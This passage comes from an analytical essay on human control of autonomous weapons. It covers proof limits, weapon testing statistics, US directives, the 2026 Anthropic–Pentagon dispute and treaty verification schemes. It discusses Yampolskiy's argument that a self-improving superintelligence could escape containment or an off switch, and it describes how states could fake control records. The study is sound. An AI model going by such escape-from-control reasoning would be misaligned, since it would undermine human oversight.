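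The proof covers only images that are almost identical to the original. Mud, a tarpaulin or a different viewing angle changes many pixels by far more than 0.01. The proof also does not show that the original answer was right. If the network mistakes a tractor for a tank, the same calculation can prove that it will make the same mistake on every almost identical image.

Researchers can prove more about networks that steer a vehicle using a few numbers, such as distance and speed, because they can state exactly which combinations are dangerous and sometimes check all of them. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge notable work on provably safe network controllers, but find that these systems are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. More computing power may extend such proofs to larger networks, but it will not by itself supply the missing definition of a civilian vehicle, because nobody can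 list all the images that show one.

### Yampolskiy's claim that advanced AI is uncontrollable

Some writers think the difficulty goes much deeper than missing definitions. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

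He first points out that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, but he finds no proof or even rigorous argument that this one is. He then considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that could control it could also control anything simpler. He thinks restricting such a system with a closed environment or an off switch would work only temporarily at best. Designing it to pursue what people want is also difficult, because people's wishes are ambiguous and conflict with each other.

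Making the machine obey would not solve the problem, because orders can be contradictory, badly worded or malicious. Yampolskiy thinks the AI would need to act more like an ideal adviser that avoids these problems. But the more a machine follows its own view of what people ought to want, the less those people control it. He concludes that AI can at best be made safer, never completely safe, and that this is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

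Yampolskiy himself quotes a strong objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. The claim that safe AI is impossible covers every design anyone could ever invent, so a single counterexample would refute it. The lack of a known solution is much weaker evidence of impossibility than a proof would be.

Even if Yampolskiy is right that superintelligence cannot be controlled, it does not follow that a weapon like Harpy cannot be. A method that controlled superintelligence, the hardest case, would also control simpler systems, but those systems may be controllable even if no such method exists. Yampolskiy accepts this. He writes that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is "in every sense fully controllable", and leaves the cases in between for later work.

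A narrow weapon's software may be as fixed as a tic-tac-toe program, but tic-tac-toe has nine squares, known rules and no hidden information. A weapon's search area contains people its designers have never seen and an enemy who wants it to fail. Engineers can therefore fully control the program without fully controlling its effects. Yampolskiy's standard of complete safety is also stricter than the law's, which requires attackers to take every feasible precaution. Partial safety is worth little if one failure could end humanity, but in a munition with a single warhead it can save most of the people who would otherwise have died.

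### General-purpose models and the Anthropic dispute

Yampolskiy's concerns apply more directly to general-purpose AI models, which can attempt almost any task described in words. In February 2026, a dispute became public between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over whether general-purpose models belong in autonomous weapons.

The Department of War already used Claude widely for intelligence analysis, operational planning and other work, and wanted permission for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to power them. He added that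 Anthropic had offered to work with the department on their reliability, but that the department had not accepted. In an interview broadcast by WBUR (2026), he described a "basic unpredictability" in these models that nobody had solved.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement (ClickOrlando, *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*, 2026). But he also said it would not let any company dictate its operational decisions (Salcedo, *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*, 2026). Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said in remarks published by SecurityWeek that he had raised scenarios such as a Chinese hypersonic missile and a drone swarm during three months of talks, and that Anthropic had offered an exception for each. He objected that he could not predict every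 use for the next 20 years.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed less about the weapons themselves than their dispute suggests, partly because "human involvement" can mean very little. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". A person can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to launch a weapon that then operates alone. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that a January memo apparently removed even this requirement, but in April the Congressional Research Service still described it as in force. The Congressional Research Service also found no public evidence that the Pentagon had put Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.

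After Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a risk to the military supply chain under two laws. On 27 August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "illegal and baseless", according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind the designation that was struck down concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law behind the one that was upheld covers "any person". Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

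Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The court did not find that AI models are reliable enough for weapons. Anthropic fears that a model will attack when it should not, which corresponds to a missed detection in runtime assurance. The Pentagon's fear that a model will stop when it should not corresponds to a false alarm. An unpredictable model may make both errors.

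Amodei's statement gives no test results for weapons, and he has a commercial interest in his company's reputation for safety. But the refusal put large contracts at risk, and Anthropic knows its own models better than outsiders do. His claim about unpredictability also fits what Simmons-Edler and colleagues call brittleness, an often rapid loss of performance when a system operates outside the conditions it was trained in. They say it is well documented, especially in more advanced systems that perform many functions.

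Both sides are partly worried about limits that developers train into the model itself, because nobody can inspect such limits separately or predict exactly when they will take effect. A separate monitor would be better for both, since engineers could verify it and commanders would know in advance when it would intervene. It could keep a drone run by a general-purpose model inside ten square kilometres of farmland, but it could not check whether the model attacked the right trucks there.

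## Testing control before a weapon is fielded

Engineers can prove that a monitor will stop a drone at a boundary, but they can only measure how often the drone picks the right truck. A state that wants to rely on its own weapon therefore has to test it, and it needs evidence for three separate claims:

- The machine behaves as its specification says.
- The operator can understand what the machine is doing and stop it in time.
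- The machine and the operator together keep wrongful attacks below a stated rate.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 applied its criteria correctly, but the criteria were too broad. An operator may stop a weapon promptly in every drill but fail to notice its real mistakes. A weapon may have a perfect record on a test range only because the range contains no civilians or civilian objects.

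The claims also need different tests. Engineers can check the machine against its specification with bench tests, flights and, for simple limits, proofs. To find out whether operators can stop it, they have to test ordinary crews rather than the people who built the weapon, and introduce faults the crews do not expect. They also need many crews, because even 10,000 trials with five operators reveal little about the hundreds who will use the weapon. They can estimate the rate of wrongful attacks only by running complete missions, with civilian objects in the area, radio links that sometimes fail and people playing the enemy.

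The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it as needed. The definition sets no time limit, so a drone that an operator could stop only after its first wrongful strike would arguably meet it.

### How many trials a low error rate takes

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no wrongful attack. If the true rate of wrongful attacks is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

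(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 100. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean trials, which would take 300 days at 100 trials a day. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the tests have not ruled out any rate below it.

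A single wrongful attack during the tests raises the number of trials required from 30,000 to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. Even a weapon that meets the state's limit will often fail to complete 30,000 trials without a wrongful attack. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, half of what the state allows, the chance of doing so is e^(−1.5), or about 22%. Testers should therefore plan for some failures and fix the number of trials in advance, so that they can't keep testing until the results look good.

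The state also has to decide whether to measure errors per truck or per mission, because a rate of 1 in 10,000 per truck is much less impressive than the same rate per mission. In the invented mission over 200 square kilometres, the munitions examined 800 civilian trucks. If they mistook only one civilian truck in 10,000 for a target, they would still wrongly nominate at least one in about 8% of such missions.

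### Why the calculation is too optimistic for weapons

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the 30,000 trials consist of 300 flights over each of 100 landscapes. If the software's mistakes depend almost entirely on the landscape, repeated flights over the same landscape add very little evidence. The 30,000 trials are then roughly equivalent to 100 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 3% instead of 0.01%.

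Averages can also hide a lack of evidence where it matters most. Suppose testers fly 28,500 trials over open country and 1,500 over towns, all without a wrongful attack. For towns alone, the upper bound is 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. A commander who plans to use the weapon in a town should rely on that figure, not the 1 in 10,000 that testers could accurately report for all 30,000 trials.

Deliberate deception is harder to test for. Testers can have people play the enemy and try decoys, jamming and camouflage. These exercises find weaknesses, but a weapon that withstands every known trick could still fail often against a new one.

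Software updates weaken the evidence further, because strictly it applies only to the version the testers flew. If developers release a new version every month and testers run 100 trials a day, each version gets at most about 3,000 trials, which gives a bound of 1 in 1,000.

An update that only changes the colour of a display does not justify discarding all the earlier test results. Engineers can run the new version on sensor recordings from earlier trials and study every case where its output differs from the old version's. Any proof for a runtime assurance monitor also still holds. But the recordings show only what the old version flew past, so if the new version searches along different roads, it will meet objects that are not in them.

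### What simulation can show

A computer can simulate 30,000 missions overnight. It can vary the fog, traffic and jamming, and include events that nobody could stage safely, such as children running towards a target. Engineers can then try to reproduce the failures outdoors and correct the cause.

A simulation that finds no errors is much weaker evidence. If mud on a truck confuses the real sensor but the simulated trucks are always clean, the error will never appear in the simulation, however many missions the computer runs.

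Testers can check a simulator against reality, but they would again need a very large number of real flights. If they repeat 300 of the simulated missions on a range and every flight matches the simulation, the simulator could still be wrong about as many as 1% of missions, by the 3/n formula. That is 100 times the rate the state wants to demonstrate, so the 30,000 simulated missions cannot establish that rate.

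Simulation is more convincing when engineers understand the physics well. It can show whether a drone will brake before a boundary, or whether a stop command will arrive in time over a slow link. It is least convincing when it has to reproduce how civilian life looks in a place the designers have never seen.

### Measuring human control

A test of human control has to include mistakes for the operator to catch. If the software rarely makes them, an operator might go through a whole trial without seeing one, so testers can insert false target nominations among the genuine ones and count how many the operator stops in time.

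This seems to require far fewer trials. Suppose the software makes no wrong nomination in 370 trials, and operators stop all 370 inserted errors. Each result shows, with 97.5% confidence, a failure rate below 1%. If both bounds hold, wrongful attacks occur in fewer than 1% of 1% of trials, or 1 in 10,000. The state would have reached its target, with at least 95% confidence overall, after 740 trials instead of 30,000.

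The reduction in trials depends on operators catching the software's own mistakes as often as the inserted ones, and it is doubtful that they would. An image that misleads the software may also mislead a person, and operators who know that testers have planted errors will look harder than they would in ordinary use. Given the experiments on automation bias, operators are also unlikely to catch every error. If they miss one in five, testers would still need 6,000 error-free machine trials, down from 30,000 without the operators' help.

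Researchers have published few measures of human control itself. Douer and Meyer's ratio for the human share of a decision is the most precise, although it does not distinguish good judgement from chance. In their later laboratory experiments, the ratio correlated strongly with what people actually contributed when they classified objects with automated help. Firlej and Taeihagh did not measure how well direct or indirect control works.

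No armed force appears to have published a trial showing how many wrongful attacks its operators stopped in time and how many they missed, though some may have classified results. Public demonstrations usually test other abilities. In March 2026, a Chinese state company showed a system in which one operator directed up to 96 drones, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026). The demonstration was evidence that one person can launch and coordinate a swarm, but it did not test whether that person would notice if one of the drones targeted a civilian bus.

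Such trials will become more important if armed forces move from approving strikes to supervising them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that envisions AI initiating actions while people monitor it and says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That doesn't show whether the person would catch the system's errors, which a trial with inserted errors would test.

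### The legal review of new weapons

Whether a weapon is acceptable depends on a legal review as well as on test results. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. For an autonomous weapon, the answer to the last question depends heavily on the tests. Reviewers can also attach conditions, such as a rule against using the weapon in towns.

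The Protocol has more than 170 parties, but researchers have generally found no more than about 20 states that regularly conduct such reviews. The United States is among them, although it never joined the Protocol. China joined, but the Lieber Institute notes that it does not publish review procedures as detailed as those of many Western states. Other governments may review weapons without saying so, because Article 36 does not require them to publish anything. It also does not prescribe a testing method or an acceptable error rate, so two states could examine the same weapon in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

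A single review works well for an artillery shell, which behaves much the same for decades, but poorly for a weapon that learns during use. Even if developers freeze the software, each new version may need another review, and an armed force that updates 20 types of weapon every month produces 240 versions a year.

Lawyers need a way to decide which software changes deserve a full review, and the size of a change is a poor guide. Rewriting the navigation software might not affect target selection, while changing one number, the confidence at which the weapon treats a match as a target, could double its wrongful attacks. It would be better to run the old and new versions on the same recorded cases and start a new review whenever the choice of targets changes noticeably. Testers would have to keep adding cases, because developers will eventually tune the software to pass a test that never changes.

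### Testing and approval under Directive 3000.09

The United States has published unusually detailed rules on testing autonomous weapons, mainly in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the directive regulates autonomous weapons without banning them, contrary to a number of news reports.

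The directive addresses parts of all three claims. It requires realistic tests and an interface that trained operators can understand. The armed services must also minimise the probability and consequences of failures, test changes made after the first operational trials, and monitor whether changes in the weapon or its surroundings make further tests necessary.

However, the directive states no maximum error rate and no number of trials. It leaves "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" to be set in later work under one of the department's under secretaries. An earlier version said that testing would "ensure" that weapons met the requirements, whereas the 2023 text says that it will "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre (2023) calls a softer requirement. The new wording is also more statistically accurate, since no number of trials without failure can guarantee that a weapon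 will meet the requirements, but testers still need to know how much confidence is sufficient.

Some weapons also need approval from senior officials at two stages. Before formal development, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the under secretary for policy and the under secretary for research and engineering must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition must agree instead of the under secretary for research and engineering, along with the other two officials. A modified weapon must go through both stages again if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the original approval.

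The directive requires no senior review for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against objects such as missiles. A new gun like Phalanx would therefore be exempt, while a new munition like Harpy would probably need review. This division is sensible because the exempt defensive weapons stay near what they protect and an operator supervises them.

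It is less clear how often the senior officials have carried out this review. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it, and Breaking Defense (2023) still could not establish whether one had gone through it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, an option Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping. Congress has since required the secretary of defense to notify it of each waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration (text in the ETO AGORA archive).

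The 2023 directive was apparently still in force in mid-November 2026, although its replacement was overdue. On 5 June, the White House memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) described the 2023 text as then current, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing AI for national security within 120 days, but required their publication only "where appropriate".

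A directive is easier to change than a law because the department can rewrite it. A Senate defence bill would put some of the directive's testing protocols into law and make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

### Fewer testers and faster approvals

The directive depends on people who have the time and independence to apply it. Much of that work falls to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who approves the operational test plans of major programmes and judges whether the weapons the office oversees have met the standards for realistic testing. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, although the directive still required as much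 work from it. A small office can still examine a few important weapons closely, but it will struggle to keep up with frequent updates to many weapons.

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The division that teaches staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Ten projects, some of them at an early stage, are too few to generalize from. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because a force would rely on monitoring to discover that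 its test results no longer applied.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 pushes for speed. Volpi Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes its instruction to remove "bureaucratic barriers" to the use of AI and its plan to use AI agents for tasks up to "kill chain execution". The strategy did not itself replace Directive 3000.09, but officials ordered to remove barriers may come to see a year of clean trials as one of them.

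Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up approval for weapons against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should complete their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and it requires anyone who rejects a request to sign an explanation.

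Some of this is reasonable. Repeating another service's tests wastes time, and delay is dangerous for a base under drone attack. But it is hard to tell which software changes are material, since reviewers may need new tests to find out. Officials who have to justify every refusal in writing also have a reason to approve doubtful cases.

Responsibility for the tests may also change. On 30 September, Hegseth launched Project Agincourt to prepare a separate military command for autonomous warfare. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names a joint task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. A force that will fight with a weapon may design more realistic trials than an outside office would, but it would also be judging a weapon it was waiting to deploy. Congress created the independent test office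 in 1983 to avoid that kind of conflict of interest.

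## Whether other states can check that a weapon is under human control

A government that tests its own weapon can examine the software, question the crews and choose the conditions. Rival governments can do none of this, but the result affects them too. If one army keeps an operator in charge of every strike and its enemy secretly does not, the enemy may react faster and keep attacking when its radio links fail. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that no outside authority can force states to keep an arms control agreement. States rely mainly on reciprocity, so a state that suspects others of cheating has a reason to cheat as well.

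Diplomats use "verification" to mean gathering and assessing evidence that other states are keeping an agreement. This differs from an engineer's check of a design and a commander's duty to verify a target.

### Why inspecting the weapon is not enough

Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, which helps them distinguish civilian fuel from material for bombs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent physical measurements that independent experts can check against objective standards. An armed drone may have the same camera, motor and warhead whether an operator must order each strike or the software chooses the targets.

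Inspectors would therefore have to examine the software, and few armed forces would let them, because a rival who knows how a drone recognises a tank can work out how to disguise one. Even if inspectors had complete access, a state could install different software soon after they left. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, note that a state can update software across a fleet far more easily than it can build more missiles. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, concludes that it is virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously. He also quotes a US government commission that called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

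### Autonomy as a set of features

Some writers trace the difficulty of verification to the idea of banning autonomous weapons as a class. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2017 viewpoint article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes lethal autonomy as "a feature set that can be added to many, if not all, weapon systems". Arms control treaties usually limit things inspectors can count or measure, such as warheads and missile ranges, but an autonomous weapon may differ from a permitted one only by a few lines of code or a switch.

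The article gives the example of a walking robot that carries explosives to a military outpost by satellite navigation. During the journey, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital, and the robot blows it up. The robot needs almost no intelligence to do this, and a ban broad enough to cover it would come close to covering cruise missiles.

This is a good argument against a treaty that tries to list forbidden machines, but a much weaker one against a rule about conduct, since the law can forbid soldiers to shoot prisoners without banning rifles. The article supports a ban and proposes to start from the principle that only moral agents should make life-and-death decisions about people. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, similarly accepts that checking a ban on autonomous weapons "as such" may be impractical, but thinks states may still be able to check whether a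 person controlled each use of force.

Another solution is to ban something that inspectors can see. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could prohibit all small armed drones, whatever their software. Cold War treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missiles instead of only those with nuclear warheads. Altmann agrees that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to check, because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible. But about 40 countries already had armed drones when he wrote, and he did not expect those countries to give them up.

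### A sealed record of each attack

The physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed checking attacks after they happen instead of inspecting weapons beforehand. Their scheme, which they wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, is for remotely operated weapons under a treaty that requires a person to select each target and order each attack. It would work as follows:

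1. The operator's console records the video and data on the screen, the commands, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
2. When the operator orders an attack, a device on the console calculates a hash, a short code that depends on every bit of the record, and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design is public.
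3. A second glass box on the weapon records when it fires and a hash of the weapon's own data. Immediately afterwards, the console sends its code to the weapon, as evidence that the two were in contact.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the codes and check the glass boxes. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. If someone questions an attack, the organisation asks for the record, calculates its hash again and compares the result with the stored code.

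The hash shows whether someone has altered a record. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, shows how a common hash function, SHA-256, reduces the whole Book of Genesis to a 64-character code. The same text always gives the same code, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, or about 10⁷⁷, so an altered record has practically no chance of matching the original code. Nobody can work out the record from its code, so a state can hand over its codes without revealing how it fights.

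In Altmann's 2024 version, the organisation would wait to check a record until it was no longer useful to the enemy, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. It would select attacks to check either at random or in response to suspicions. For example, a weapon might have reacted too quickly for a person to have been involved, or a swarm might have split into more groups than the state could plausibly have had operators for.

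### What the seal proves

Suppose a drone fires a missile at a truck at 14:02:10, and villagers say that the truck was carrying vegetables. The console's hash is timestamped 14:02:07. Six months later, the state hands over a record in which the operator looks at the truck for two seconds and then orders the strike. The record matches the hash, which it would not do if an official had changed the two seconds to 30. The inspectors therefore know that nobody altered the record after the attack, and that the console issued an order three seconds before the drone fired.

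Inspectors cannot tell from how long an approval took whether the operator exercised any judgement. An approval within two seconds looks like a reflex, but an operator can also stare at a screen for 30 seconds without thinking. Inspectors with many records could look for patterns. For example, 200 consecutive approvals within two seconds each would be strong evidence against a claim of meaningful human control.

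Other states also cannot tell whether the record was true when the console sealed it, because the hash only reveals changes made afterward. A state could let a program issue the orders and add old footage of an operator's hands to the record. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They suggest requiring the operator and commander to carry physical keys, but a dishonest state could leave both keys in the console.

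The largest gap is that the scheme can check only attacks that leave a code. Suppose a state seals 1,000 records of attacks, of which 20 are fakes that inspectors would recognise. If they examine 50 records at random, they will find at least one fake nearly two-thirds of the time. But if the state carries out those 20 attacks with unregistered drones that have no glass box, random checks will never find them. Witnesses, video or wreckage would have to show that an attack took place, and the organisation could then ask why it had received no code.

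A missing code would be suspicious but not conclusive, because jamming can also cause it. In Ukraine, some drones lose their link after the operator has chosen a vehicle and before they hit it. The console would record the order but could not send the order's code to the drone. Many of these drones also destroy themselves, along with any glass box they carry. Altmann proposes that such weapons send their data to the console before the attack, but the enemy may already be jamming the link. He lists the rules for self-destroying weapons and a systematic study of cheating among the work still to be done.

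Altmann considers the extra cost negligible, since armed forces already record their remote attacks and the software exists. The Communications of the ACM article, by contrast, predicted that the verification schemes proposed up to then would be extremely difficult and costly to enforce. Altmann is probably right about the software. But the 2013 scheme would require a state to register every remotely operated weapon and let inspectors examine its glass box periodically, a heavy burden for an army with tens of thousands of cheap drones.

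The delay is another weakness. Mittelsteadt quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who said that verification should detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit of it. A state could win a short war with autonomous weapons before anyone opened a record. The scheme would therefore do more to deter cheating and settle disputes than to protect an army from surprise.

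Verification would need to change if a treaty allowed some weapons to choose targets within limits set before launch. The commander could seal the search area, duration and target profile in advance, and inspectors could later compare them with the flight record. This would show whether the weapon had stayed within its limits, but not whether the commander had good reason to think the limits would protect civilians.

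### Narrower inspections and tamper-proof chips

Mittelsteadt tries to make inspection less intrusive by limiting it to the relevant part of a weapon. In his drone example, inspectors examine only the subsystem that releases weapons and trace where its instructions come from, without access to fuel management or other systems. If every order to fire has to pass through a simple checkpoint that accepts orders only from the operator's console, the inspectors don't need to understand the rest of the software. But if an order can come from a part of the drone they can't examine, they must assume that the software there could give it.

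The inspectors could then store a hash of the code they had examined and check the drone's code against it on a later visit, or have a device on the drone calculate and transmit the hash regularly. A changed hash would show that the code had been updated but not whether the update was harmless, so frequent updates would require frequent inspections. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that current weapons may not divide neatly into open and closed parts, and that greater openness makes them more vulnerable to hackers.

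He also suggests looking for specialised AI chips as a first check, but he notes that ordinary processors may be enough for small drones. A check for AI would also miss weapons that select targets without it, such as mines.

More recent proposals would build the check into the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second processor, which monitors the data going in and out. The second processor can sign statements about what the chip is doing without revealing the details. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret key used for signing and can also destroy the AI chip. The design is meant mainly for data centres, but *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses using it to prove that a drone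 requires a human in the loop.

Unlike the sealed records, such a chip could provide evidence before an attack. But a state could replace it with an unrestricted one when war begins, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this "a very difficult problem". Other states would also have to check that the chip controlled the weapon, without learning too much about the rest of the drone. Aarne and Petrie add that nobody yet knows how far engineers can translate arms control commitments into rules a chip can check. A chip might be able to check that the weapon fires only after a signed command from the console, but it could not check that the operator understood the image.

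If a chip only reported on the drone, a state could stop the reports at any moment. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could survive this if both sides wanted it to continue and could respond in kind. A chip that enforced the rule would give a stronger guarantee, but a commander might fear that it would disable the weapon in battle. The technology is also immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, cites a source that describes remote enforcement through hardware as "highly speculative" and "unproven".

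### Do rules need verification?

Many rules of war have no system for checking compliance. One is the protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, which the parties to the CCW adopted in 1995. Scharre and Lamberth judge that this ban has worked remarkably well so far. Gubrud and Altmann say that states also regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, which have no compliance measures either. On this view, negotiators can agree on a rule for autonomous weapons first and rely on intelligence services, journalists and fear of retaliation to uphold it.

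The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a blinding laser leaves characteristic injuries. If dozens of soldiers came back from the same battle with burned retinas, their doctors would have good evidence of a violation. One injured soldier would not prove a violation, since the protocol does not cover blinding as a side effect of lawful use, such as aiming a laser at enemy optics. But a truck destroyed by an autonomous drone may look exactly like one destroyed by a remotely piloted drone, so wreckage alone could not settle the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya.

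Gubrud and Altmann describe the independent monitor run by campaigners as the de facto verification system for the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. Its researchers benefit because these weapons leave identifiable physical remains.

Autonomous attacks may still leave evidence. A force that keeps hitting moving targets while its communications are jammed, or reacts within a fraction of a second, probably doesn't have an operator controlling each strike. An enemy might also capture a drone with its memory intact. Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons would need testing on a scale that is hard to hide. But if a treaty permits some autonomous weapons, a state could develop forbidden functions under cover of the permitted tests.

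Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons also differ in military value, which Scharre and Lamberth consider the most important influence on whether states want arms control. They note that most successful bans concern weapons that are not particularly effective. An army without blinding lasers can still shoot at enemy soldiers, but giving up autonomous attacks may leave it with no way to use its drones under heavy jamming.

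The European think tank cep therefore argues, in *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, that meaningful human control is strategically defensible only alongside international commitments that states can verify. Otherwise, it says, states that restrain themselves would accept disadvantages that their rivals avoid. This is too sweeping, because some limits put a state at little disadvantage. A navy can limit a ship's defensive gun to incoming missiles without knowing what its rivals do, and an army loses no lawful advantage when an operator stops a drone from striking a farmer's truck. The argument is much more persuasive for a rule that every drone must hold fire when it loses its link to its operator, since an enemy that secretly ignored the rule could jam the other side's drones to stop them from firing while its own kept attacking.

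## What states have agreed to require

States have been cautious about accepting limits on their weapons when they cannot check each other's. In September 2026, after more than a decade of talks, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in a non-binding expert report that lawful use of autonomous weapons requires "control and human judgment". In November they gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, but did not decide whether it will be a treaty.

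### From principles to a draft text

In 2018 the GGE agreed only that people must retain responsibility for the use of force, which might include intervening in a weapon's operation. A year later it adopted eleven guiding principles, including one that human-machine interaction should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law. The interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, depending on the weapon and the situation. Almost any weapon could meet this principle, because an army could point to human involvement in the weapon's design, testing or launch.

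The GGE's 2023 report was more specific. As Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises it, states should limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operations, and should train its operators. The CCW's parties then asked the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without prejudging whether it would be a binding protocol, a political declaration or something else.

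The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), and from 2024 he worked with a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), opens by warning that nothing in it would count as agreed until there was consensus on the whole text. Its central requirement was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combined the campaigners' word "control" with something close to the American "appropriate", so both sides could find their own position in it.

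In den Bosch told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that some states wanted new rules because they saw gaps in accountability, since humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines.

### The measures in the July draft

The chair circulated a draft of the final report on 7 July 2026, according to the document list of UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. Its paragraph 36 turned the phrase into practical measures, which Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists:

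- A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon, so that a person can assess legal obligations and ethical considerations.
- Users restrict the scale of the operation, the types of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements.
- Only a person can change the weapon's target and mission parameters.
- People can deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

The list covers limits before launch, bounds on the machine's own behaviour, and termination. It does not require a person to approve each strike. It also sets no numerical limits, so a commander who confined a swarm to one province for one month would arguably have restricted its area and duration, although nobody could foresee all the strikes it might make.

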